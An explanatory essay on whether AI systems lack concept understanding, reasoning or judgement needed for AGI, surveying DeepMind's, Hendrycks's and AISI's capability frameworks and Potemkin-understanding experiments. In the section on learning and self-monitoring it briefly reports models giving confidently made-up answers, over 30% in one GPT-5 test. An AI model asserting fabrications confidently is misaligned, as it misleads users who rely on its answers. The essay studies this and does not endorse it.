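# Are concept understanding, reasoning and judgement barriers to artificial general intelligence?

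## What does it mean to say that AI lacks a capacity general intelligence needs?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Researchers disagree about whether one already exists. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. Many others think AGI does not yet exist, often because they believe current systems lack some mental capacity. A capacity here is a general ability, such as reasoning or judgement, rather than success on one task. Other candidates for the missing capacity are understanding of concepts, a causal model of the world, self-monitoring and lasting learning. Researchers who list such capacities disagree about which one is missing.

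The claim that AI lacks a capacity general intelligence needs is harder to test than it looks, because it depends on which systems count as "AI", how general intelligence is defined, what counts as having the capacity, and whether the lack is permanent. Researchers who accept the same experimental results can still disagree about any of these.

### How a language model is made

Most of the argument concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable values called weights. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

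Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the usual stages. Developers start with random weights and run up to trillions of tokens of text through the network, much of it from the web. At every position the network gives each possible next token a probability, and an optimisation procedure then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. In symbols, this pretraining looks for the weights Θ that maximise

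$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$

where $u_i$ is the token at position *i* and the *k* tokens before it are the context. The formula contains no term for truth or meaning, and much of the suspicion about language models starts there. On the other hand, a network that has to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook will do better if its weights capture some chemistry, and van Duijn and colleagues hold that pretraining does give models knowledge of the world as well as of language.

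A pretrained network continues text, which makes it a poor assistant, so developers then train it on sample instructions with good responses and on people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, they add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program scores each one +1 if the code compiles or the numerical answer is right and −1 if not. Training then makes the better attempts more probable relative to the others. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. But the method needs a checker, and no simple program can check the answer to a question such as whether a research project is worth doing.

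Training of this sort produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps that help them reach an answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that the transformer, the network design behind most current models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Each extra token it writes gives it another pass.

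The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's inputs, keeps notes, runs tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and feeds the results back. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, and only further training changes them. Whatever the model picks up during the task is stored in its context, which is the text it is currently working from, or in files that the harness keeps.

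A neural network that counts letters badly may be part of a system that counts them perfectly by running code. Does that AI lack the ability to count? *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends judging the whole system, including its built-in tools. It acknowledges that this is odd, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

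### What counts as general intelligence

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could be used in place of human intelligence in essentially any operation. Burnell and colleagues recount that Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term caught on as a kind of protest by some researchers who thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its older goal.

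Since then, definitions of AGI have diverged. Burnell and colleagues treat AGI as matching human cognitive abilities. They divide these abilities into ten faculties and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will probably be unable to do some things that most people can. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others focus on how a system acquires skills, and would require it to learn any new one from about as little experience as a person needs. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, sets a higher standard. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes him as saying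 that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason much better.

Whether a weakness counts as a barrier depends on what AGI means. For example, systems with fixed weights have difficulty learning lastingly from experience. If AGI means matching every human faculty, a serious weakness in such learning is a barrier by definition, because learning is one of the ten faculties. If AGI means doing most paid work, the weakness matters only as far as the work requires such learning, and keeping good notes and training a new model every few months might be enough instead. If AGI means learning efficiently, this ability is almost all that matters, and a system without it could do every desk job in the economy and still not qualify.

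Some people reject the question itself. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that standard AGI arrived years ago, so no missing capacity can be a barrier to it. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, "a capacity that general intelligence needs" refers to nothing, though one can still ask what a particular system cannot do.

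### What counts as having the capacity

Two researchers who agree on the system and on the sense of AGI may still disagree about what it takes to have a capacity, most sharply about what it takes to have understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts accounts of understanding into two families. On an ability-based account, to understand something is to be able to do things such as predict it, solve problems about it, and say what would happen if circumstances changed. On a model-based account, to understand something is to have the right things inside, for instance a representation that mirrors how the parts of the subject depend on one another.

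Either account can include further requirements. Some philosophers require a system's ability to come from the right sort of contact with the subject, so that its use of the word "strawberry" traces back to actual strawberries. Others require experience, so that understanding another person's grief may depend on knowing what grief feels like.

Chen and colleagues test the accounts by asking which of two simple programs has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the matching entry from a table of past observations. EQUATION computes the distance as d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can lose points because its formula ignores air friction,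 whose effect is already included in LOOK-UP's observations.

A model-based account favours EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP contains a list. EQUATION's lower score doesn't change this, since on this account a score is at best indirect evidence of what a system contains.

An ability-based account can favour either LOOK-UP or EQUATION, depending on which ability it counts. If the ability is scoring well on that test, LOOK-UP does better, by seven points. If it is predicting falls in general, the natural test is a time that the table does not cover. If the table lists only whole seconds, for example, EQUATION gives about 31 metres for 2.5 seconds, while LOOK-UP has no entry to return. An ability-based account that counts performance on new cases therefore favours EQUATION too. Many AI researchers use the word "understanding" in this way, treating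 a failure to generalise as a failure to understand.

If we add a requirement about history, whether the programs understand depends on facts that the example leaves open. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct tie to particular objects falling through air, and one might grant it a narrow understanding of how those objects fall. It would be too generous to say that it understands gravity. EQUATION's formula very likely comes from measurements too, and could support the claim that EQUATION understands gravity. A requirement about experience gives no ready way to separate the two programs.

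Both core accounts have a weakness. A system might have the right representation and never use it, like a student whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. And an ability always extends beyond the tests anyone has run, so it has to be inferred from a score. Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts, but for AGI the choice depends partly on the definition. Burnell and colleagues consider what a system accomplishes, not how, and OpenAI's charter also focuses on output. Under either definition, a purely internal deficit is a barrier only if it shows up somewhere in behaviour, so examining a system's internals is mostly a way to predict where its behaviour will fail.

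### Failing a test and lacking the competence

Much of the evidence about models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same problems and people can compare the results. A good one to picture is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up miniature, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

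```
             input      output
Example 1    1 0 0      0 0 1
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0

Example 2    0 0 2      2 0 0
             0 2 0      0 2 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0

New grid     3 0 0        ?
             3 3 0
             0 0 0
```

The first example fits several rules. The coloured cell may have slid to the right-hand edge, or the grid may have made a quarter turn clockwise or been mirrored from left to right. In the second example, a coloured cell moves from the top right corner to the top left, which rules out the slide and the quarter turn. Mirroring fits both examples, so the answer has 0 0 3 in the top row, 0 3 3 in the middle and an empty bottom row. Real ARC puzzles mostly use larger grids and stranger rules.

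A table of past answers is little help on ARC, because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. Van Duijn and colleagues list ARC scores as coming from a private set of puzzles, a common precaution against test puzzles appearing in a model's training data. Exams written for people seldom have that protection. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine that scores well on the bar exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score can.

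Any benchmark score measures performance, while competence is the capacity behind it. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a student who knows the material can perform badly because they freeze in the exam. Linguists and psychologists have long drawn this distinction, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines' strange mistakes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

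Machines can get the right answers by relying on irrelevant cues. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Mitchell describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs. An important cue was the presence of a ruler, which photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include.

Language models can also perform below their ability on a test, as people with exam nerves do, though for different reasons. Millière and Rathkopf report an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models track English grammar. Hu and Frank asked models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. The probabilities often showed a better command of grammar than the answers did. Having to state a judgement was an extra demand that hid some of what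 the models could do.

Unfair comparisons can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Sometimes a model needs more computation. One experimental network refines its answer over repeated internal steps. Given a sentence about glow sticks and jars with a noun missing, it chose the wrong noun after a few steps and the right one after more.

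Claims of hidden competence can become an excuse, because almost any failure can be blamed on circumstances and "ideal conditions" is a vague phrase. Such a claim is much more credible when somebody has removed the supposed obstacle and the failure has gone away, as it did for Lampinen, than when nobody has tried. Hidden competence is also less useful to employers and to anyone who uses the charter's definition of AGI, because they need performance under ordinary conditions.

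### How much the claim rules out

People who say that AI lacks a capacity can mean anything from "no machine will ever have it" to "it does not always work". The philosopher John Searle comes close to the first claim with his 1980 Chinese room argument that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding them, however good the resulting behaviour. Better test scores cannot refute this, because Searle denies that scores are evidence of understanding. But his argument doesn't imply that AI will fail at any job, so he could be entirely right and AGI in the economic sense could still arrive.

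Other critics say only that the present design lacks the capacity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that models which generate text token by token lack, in principle, an internal model of the world, and he proposes a different architecture. One clear case of such a network with a working world model would refute him, although people argue about whether a given case is clear. The exact wording of the claim also matters, because a network may be unable to do something in a single pass but able to do it when it writes out its steps or runs code.

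A much milder claim is that current training fails to produce the capacity in a design that could have it. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example from Vafa and colleagues' study of the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games passed tests for a coherent internal picture of the game, while one trained on human championship games did not. Random play probably reaches positions that good players avoid. A lack of this kind stops being a barrier once somebody finds the right data and pays for the training.

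Finally, a system may have the capacity but use it unreliably. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that can say correctly what another person believes, but then fail to act accordingly. Prompts that make a model think about the other party first tend to help, which suggests that the model had the ability but wasn't using it. Even rare failures matter in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and any one failure ruins the result, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

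## Which capacities do the main accounts say are missing?

Three detailed lists of what AI systems lack appeared between October 2025 and March 2026. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up a set of ten faculties. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned a theory of human intelligence into a score from 0% to 100%. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues interviewed experts about what stands between current systems and the automation of most mental work.

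Earlier critics named fewer missing capacities but considered them more fundamental. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman argued that neural networks would need changes in both what they learn and how they learn it.

| Account | How the authors drew up the list | What they treat as basic | What would close the gap |
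|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | From psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | Perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions; problem solving and social cognition combine these | No single threshold; beating the median adult in all ten faculties is one mark, and the 99th percentile is a stricter one |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | From a theory that groups people's results on mental tests | General knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing, speed | A score of 100% |
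| Heitmann and colleagues | From a literature review, interviews and a workshop | Success at work: hard-to-check tasks, long tasks, messy settings, reliability, adaptability, original insight | AI that can automate most mental work |
| Lake and colleagues | By comparing how people and neural networks learn | Causal models, intuitive physics and psychology, building new ideas from familiar parts, learning to learn | Machines that learn as quickly and flexibly as people |

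### Where the lists come from

Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on more than a century of testing people. Psychologists gave large groups many tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, the tests probably share an underlying ability. The theory places broad abilities, such as reasoning, above narrow ones, such as induction. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one to one now follow it, whether or not their designers mention it.

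Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence, including brain imaging and studies of patients. Studies of patients are useful because an injury can remove one ability and spare another. People with amnesia, for example, can learn a new skill but fail to retain new facts, which is a reason to list the two kinds of learning separately.

Heitmann and colleagues started from jobs rather than from mental capacities, and their report gives eight indicators of progress. A shorter summary, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), describes the six weaknesses in the table above. Some of these are hardly mental capacities. "Messy settings", for instance, refers to results such as Anthropic's experiment in which its model Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. Many different faults could cause such a failure.

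Researchers disagree about whether scaling up large language models will be enough for AGI or whether the field needs a fundamentally different approach. AISI says it mostly interviewed people who expect scaling to be enough, because it wanted to study obstacles in the relatively near future. The absence of causal models from its list is therefore weak evidence that they don't matter. Even in this group, some interviewees thought AGI was impossible without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

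### What would count as success

Burnell and colleagues propose giving an AI system and a group of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools. The tasks should be private, and a third party should audit them and the results. For each of ten faculties, evaluators then calculate the percentage of people the system beat. These percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Beating the median adult in all ten faculties is a demanding standard that most adults would fail. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. People's mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the real proportion is higher, but it is surely well under half. A system could fail to meet this standard and still have more even abilities than most of the people in the sample.

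The DeepMind paper profiles three invented systems and no real ones, so it doesn't show which capacities current systems lack. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks aren't good enough, with large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Critics often say that AI systems lack two of these, metacognition and learning.

Hendrycks and colleagues did publish scores, for two OpenAI models:

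| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

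GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing. This scoring treated GPT-4 as unable to handle images or sound, so its zeros there reflect missing inputs and outputs more than poor thinking. Reasoning contributed seven points and mathematics six. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

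The totals depend heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Some choices within the domains look odder, such as giving planning 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, argues that the theory of human abilities originated independently, but that weighting the domains and adapting the tests to machines involved later, discretionary choices.

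Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores, which conflicts with their comparison of a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. If they used the lowest domain score instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of domain scores along with the total.

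Both scores are also old. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but in August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he gave no new scores.

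AISI gives no total, but it suggests evidence to look for under each weakness, such as AI entries winning essay prizes, or methods for updating a model's weights from new experience that work outside the laboratory. One item on its list quickly became outdated. In 2025 most of its interviewees agreed that AI systems failed to produce original insights of scientific value. By August 2026, the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) was covering recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics. But AISI itself gives mathematics as an example of a field where answers are easy to check, so these breakthroughs are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

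### Accounts that name one central lack

When Lake and colleagues wrote, the impressive neural networks recognised images and played video games. One of their examples was a network that had practised each Atari game for hundreds of hours, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for about two hours. They thought people learn faster because people have causal models that explain what they see, intuitive theories of how objects and other people behave, and a habit of building new ideas from parts they already have.

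Other critics tend to emphasise one main capacity. Melanie Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes both world models (internal representations of how things work) and analogy, and that she doesn't think large language models have that capacity yet. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, not by its skill at familiar ones. Yann LeCun thinks a machine must learn a predictive model of the physical world and plan with it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks won't generalise reliably unless they are combined with explicit symbols and rules. The computer scientist Judea Pearl says machines lack a causal model, which can be used to predict what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as which things usually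 occur together. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves "judgement" for a system committed to the world that its symbols are about.

The claim that AI systems lack one central capacity is easier to refute than a long list of missing capacities. If one lack explains many failures, supplying it should repair many of them together, and a system that overcame those failures without it would be evidence against the claim. Separate capacities on a list can improve in any order without contradicting the list.

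### Agreement about learning, and what it hides

The accounts cite lasting learning more often than any other missing capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero for it and call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. AISI includes it under adaptability. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or within their context, and say that systems must keep what they learn to behave robustly. Two papers by researchers who want a broader kind of "cognitive" AI list similar gaps. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) lists adaptive learning as a deficiency of current systems, and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists weak persistent memory.

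The accounts agree less about what would count as a remedy. Suppose a harness saves notes about every conversation, and the model looks them up when it needs them. Burnell and colleagues assess how well the whole system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so good enough notes would count. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They object to very long contexts and document search because, they argue, both hide the absence of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

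Part of this dispute is about facts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that long contexts take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, systems that rely on contortions will also fail behavioural tests that run long enough, and the two groups will agree on the result. They would disagree only about a system that passed those tests with its weights fixed, which would have no deficit under a behavioural definition of AGI.

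Self-monitoring also appears in several accounts, under different headings. Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition as a separate faculty that covers knowing one's limits, noticing errors and changing strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such domain, but 4 of their 10 points for memory retrieval depend on not making things up, and both models scored zero on those. AISI treats confident errors as a reliability problem and adds that they may not reveal a lack of ability, since training can reward confident claims. Khoja and Hiscott offer some support for this explanation, reporting that in 2025 GPT-5 gave made-up answers to more than 30% of the questions on one factual test, while Anthropic's models did so far less often. Such a large difference between companies using broadly similar designs suggests that training is a major influence on how often models make up answers.

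People can also accept the same list and disagree about how hard the items are. Khoja and Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on scale, are both co-authors of the Hendrycks definition. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap it identifies except continual learning, which they think needs one breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. *Bridging the Gap* presents its seven missing capacities as faults in the architecture of current systems.

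### "Reasoning" means several things

Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as reaching valid conclusions by applying logical principles or drawing inferences, and they include mathematics and analogy. They put planning under executive functions, and working out what another person believes under social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues instead include both of these in "on-the-spot reasoning", which they define as solving new problems that learned habits alone can't handle, and they treat mathematics as a separate domain. AISI has no heading for reasoning, and its summary mentions long chains of reasoning mainly as a way to test reliability. In the term "reasoning model", "reasoning" refers only to the written intermediate steps.

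GPT-5's reasoning can be called excellent if the term includes mathematics, but it also had gaps, since the model scored 7 out of 10 in the reasoning domain. It lost two points on induction, which means discovering the rule behind some examples, and one on a card-sorting test where the player has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

Burnell and colleagues add that automatic pattern matching wouldn't typically count as reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their decision to consider only what a system accomplishes, because a system that applies a rule and one that matches patterns can give identical answers. In practice, the evaluator has to use unfamiliar problems and hope that pattern matching fails on them.

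### Basic capacity or by-product?

LeCun considers an internal model of the physical world a foundation that other abilities depend on. The Hendrycks definition covers intuitive physics mainly through a test of whether a short video is physically plausible, one of several tests that share the 4% for visual perception. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance on one such test, but they expected ordinary engineering to bring large improvements. A model that failed the video test completely could still score above 95% overall. If LeCun is right, no model should score that high while failing the test, because a system without the foundation would also lose points on many other tests.

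Causal knowledge has a similarly modest place in the DeepMind framework. Burnell and colleagues class it under memory, as a form of common sense, and its use under problem solving. Pearl would find it strange to class the difference between causes and correlations with general knowledge. The framework puts concept formation under learning and describes it as picking out the key features of objects or events, which makes generalisation possible. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list concept formation separately, though their induction tests probably depend on it.

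The accounts disagree about whether original insight is a separate capacity. AISI lists it as a distinct weakness, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat scientific discovery as a kind of problem solving that draws on several faculties. They also don't count creativity as a faculty, because quality is subjective and novelty plus quality may just describe intelligent behaviour in general. On this view, original insight doesn't require its own module. The accounts differ on reliability too. AISI considers occasional errors an obstacle because they accumulate in long tasks, whereas the DeepMind protocol treats variation between repeated attempts as a source of measurement uncertainty. Averaging over attempts would improve the measurement but could hide the unreliability that worries an employer.

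Judgement is nearly absent from the three lists. AISI comes closest when it remarks that some decisions need aesthetic or intuitive judgements that are hard to rate. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word for a listening test with questions such as which of two notes is higher. If Cantwell Smith is right that judgement is the central missing capacity, a system could lack it and still do very well on either set of tests.

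An experiment can occasionally show which capacity a failure comes from. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the solver works out the pattern in a set of shapes and picks the shape that completes it. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when they received the puzzles as images. When the models received text descriptions of the same puzzles, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and they beat most people. Much of their apparent difficulty with reasoning was therefore difficulty with vision. Whoever describes a picture in words has already decided what its parts are, which may be some of the work of solving the puzzle, but the models still had to find the rule.

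### Are human faculties the right map?

The DeepMind and Hendrycks lists both come from the study of people. Burnell and colleagues think it possible, even likely, that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to artificial systems, and they expect such systems to have processes that people lack. They added "text perception" to their taxonomy because language models receive text directly as tokens, whereas people take it in through their eyes or fingers. This difference helps to explain why models can have trouble with spelling. The taxonomy also leaves out the usual division between short-term and long-term memory, because it describes mechanisms of the human brain. Hendrycks and colleagues kept that division, and 30% of their score depends on three kinds of memory.

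Factor analysis groups abilities by how they vary from person to person. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so an employer can infer much more than mathematical ability from a mathematics exam. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The correlations that justify inferring general ability from a person's score may not hold for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same property in people and machines, and no amount of validation on people can settle it.

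Mitchell takes up some researchers' description of AI systems as "alien intelligences" in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay that grew out of her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. She argues that tests designed for people can mislead when given to machines, because machines have very unhuman mechanisms, including vast memorisation. She proposes borrowing methods from scientists who study babies and animals.

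One of her cases is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. Then the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using slight changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop.

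Her other main case took much longer. A 2007 study reported that babies as young as six months preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scenes but never bounced in the hindering ones. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when the puppet bounced in both, they chose evenly. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

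Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth. Her six principles are to watch for one's own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments against rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate the mechanism behind a score, separate performance from competence, and study errors and publish negative results. Burnell and colleagues follow some of this advice by using private tasks in varied formats, but they differ from her on mechanism. She cares about mechanism because a system that reaches right answers by an unintended route may fail when conditions change, as Hans did when he couldn't see a face.

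If AGI means matching people across the full range of mental tasks, the list of human faculties is still the right place to look for requirements, however differently the machine works inside. A low score in one faculty shows that a system falls short of people there, but not why. It doesn't show that the system lacks one corresponding part, or that a single repair would fix everything under that heading.

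Mitchell also questions the standard itself. She told Riley that individual people aren't very general either, and that human generality comes more from living among other people. A typical adult can consult colleagues, books and specialists. Comparing one system with one adult leaves out most of that help unless both are free to ask for it.

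## Do models understand the concepts they can define?

Language models nearly always answer correctly when asked to define a concept such as a haiku or the sunk cost fallacy. People who can define a concept clearly usually have some ability to use it, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that this often isn't true of models. The reason is harder to establish, because a model may fail to apply a rule it has, or may never have found the intended rule.

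*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then produced lines for an ABAB poem that didn't rhyme. When asked, the model recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues call failures like this "potemkins", after the Potemkin villages that were only façades.

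### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

An exam covers a tiny part of its subject, but we trust it because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than the correct 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one or two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that assigns 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ is then a minimal set of strings for which

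$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{and}\ f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f = f^*$

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. But this guarantee covers only the interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. Suppose that people either understand haikus or think they follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. Then a single question, whether a certain 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, is a keystone set. A model that accepts only 5-7-5 poems that mention nature would answer this question correctly, but it would also reject a valid haiku about a bus. Mancoridis and colleagues say that such a model has potemkin understanding.

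A good exam score still predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same kind, but it may not predict how well the model uses the concept in other ways. How doubtful that second prediction is depends on how often models have such odd interpretations, which takes an experiment to find out.

### Defining and using 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The tests covered 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers treated a correct definition as an initial sign that a model understood a concept. The models then had to use each concept in three ways: decide whether something was an example of it, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text or game so that it became an example or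 stopped being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

The classification score of 0.55 means that the models got about 27.5% of the items wrong. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. They did not scale the rates for generating and editing, where 40% of the attempts failed.

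These averages cover very different results. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to generate a game. The game theory tasks were exacting. One asked for a game whose equilibrium has a player choosing an action with a stated probability. A model that understood equilibria could still fail this through bad arithmetic. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so it largely determines the editing average. Models did worst at classification on psychological biases. The items were posts from a Reddit forum, and the correct answer was the majority view of three hired experts, so some of the labels must have been debatable.

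Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same items to people who could define the concepts, so there is no human failure rate to compare with these numbers. They judged that the tasks weren't too hard for people, and printed a selection of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. Those examples are reasonable evidence that some of the errors are strange. But plenty of economics students can recite the definition of a mixed-strategy equilibrium and couldn't construct a game to a given specification. The argument about exams depends on definitions being a poorer guide to ability for models than for people, and the results show only that they were a poor guide to what these models could do.

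Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer exams that added several classification questions, and found that passing them made later success only modestly more likely. But their standard for later success was strict, because a model had to answer ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would do this for only about 35% of concepts.

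Another of their tests checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it needs no human baseline. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged their own texts in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is equivalent to guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Such low scores make it hard to argue that language models must be inconsistent in this way. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed on 39% of generation tasks and 52% of editing tasks after correctly defining the concept.

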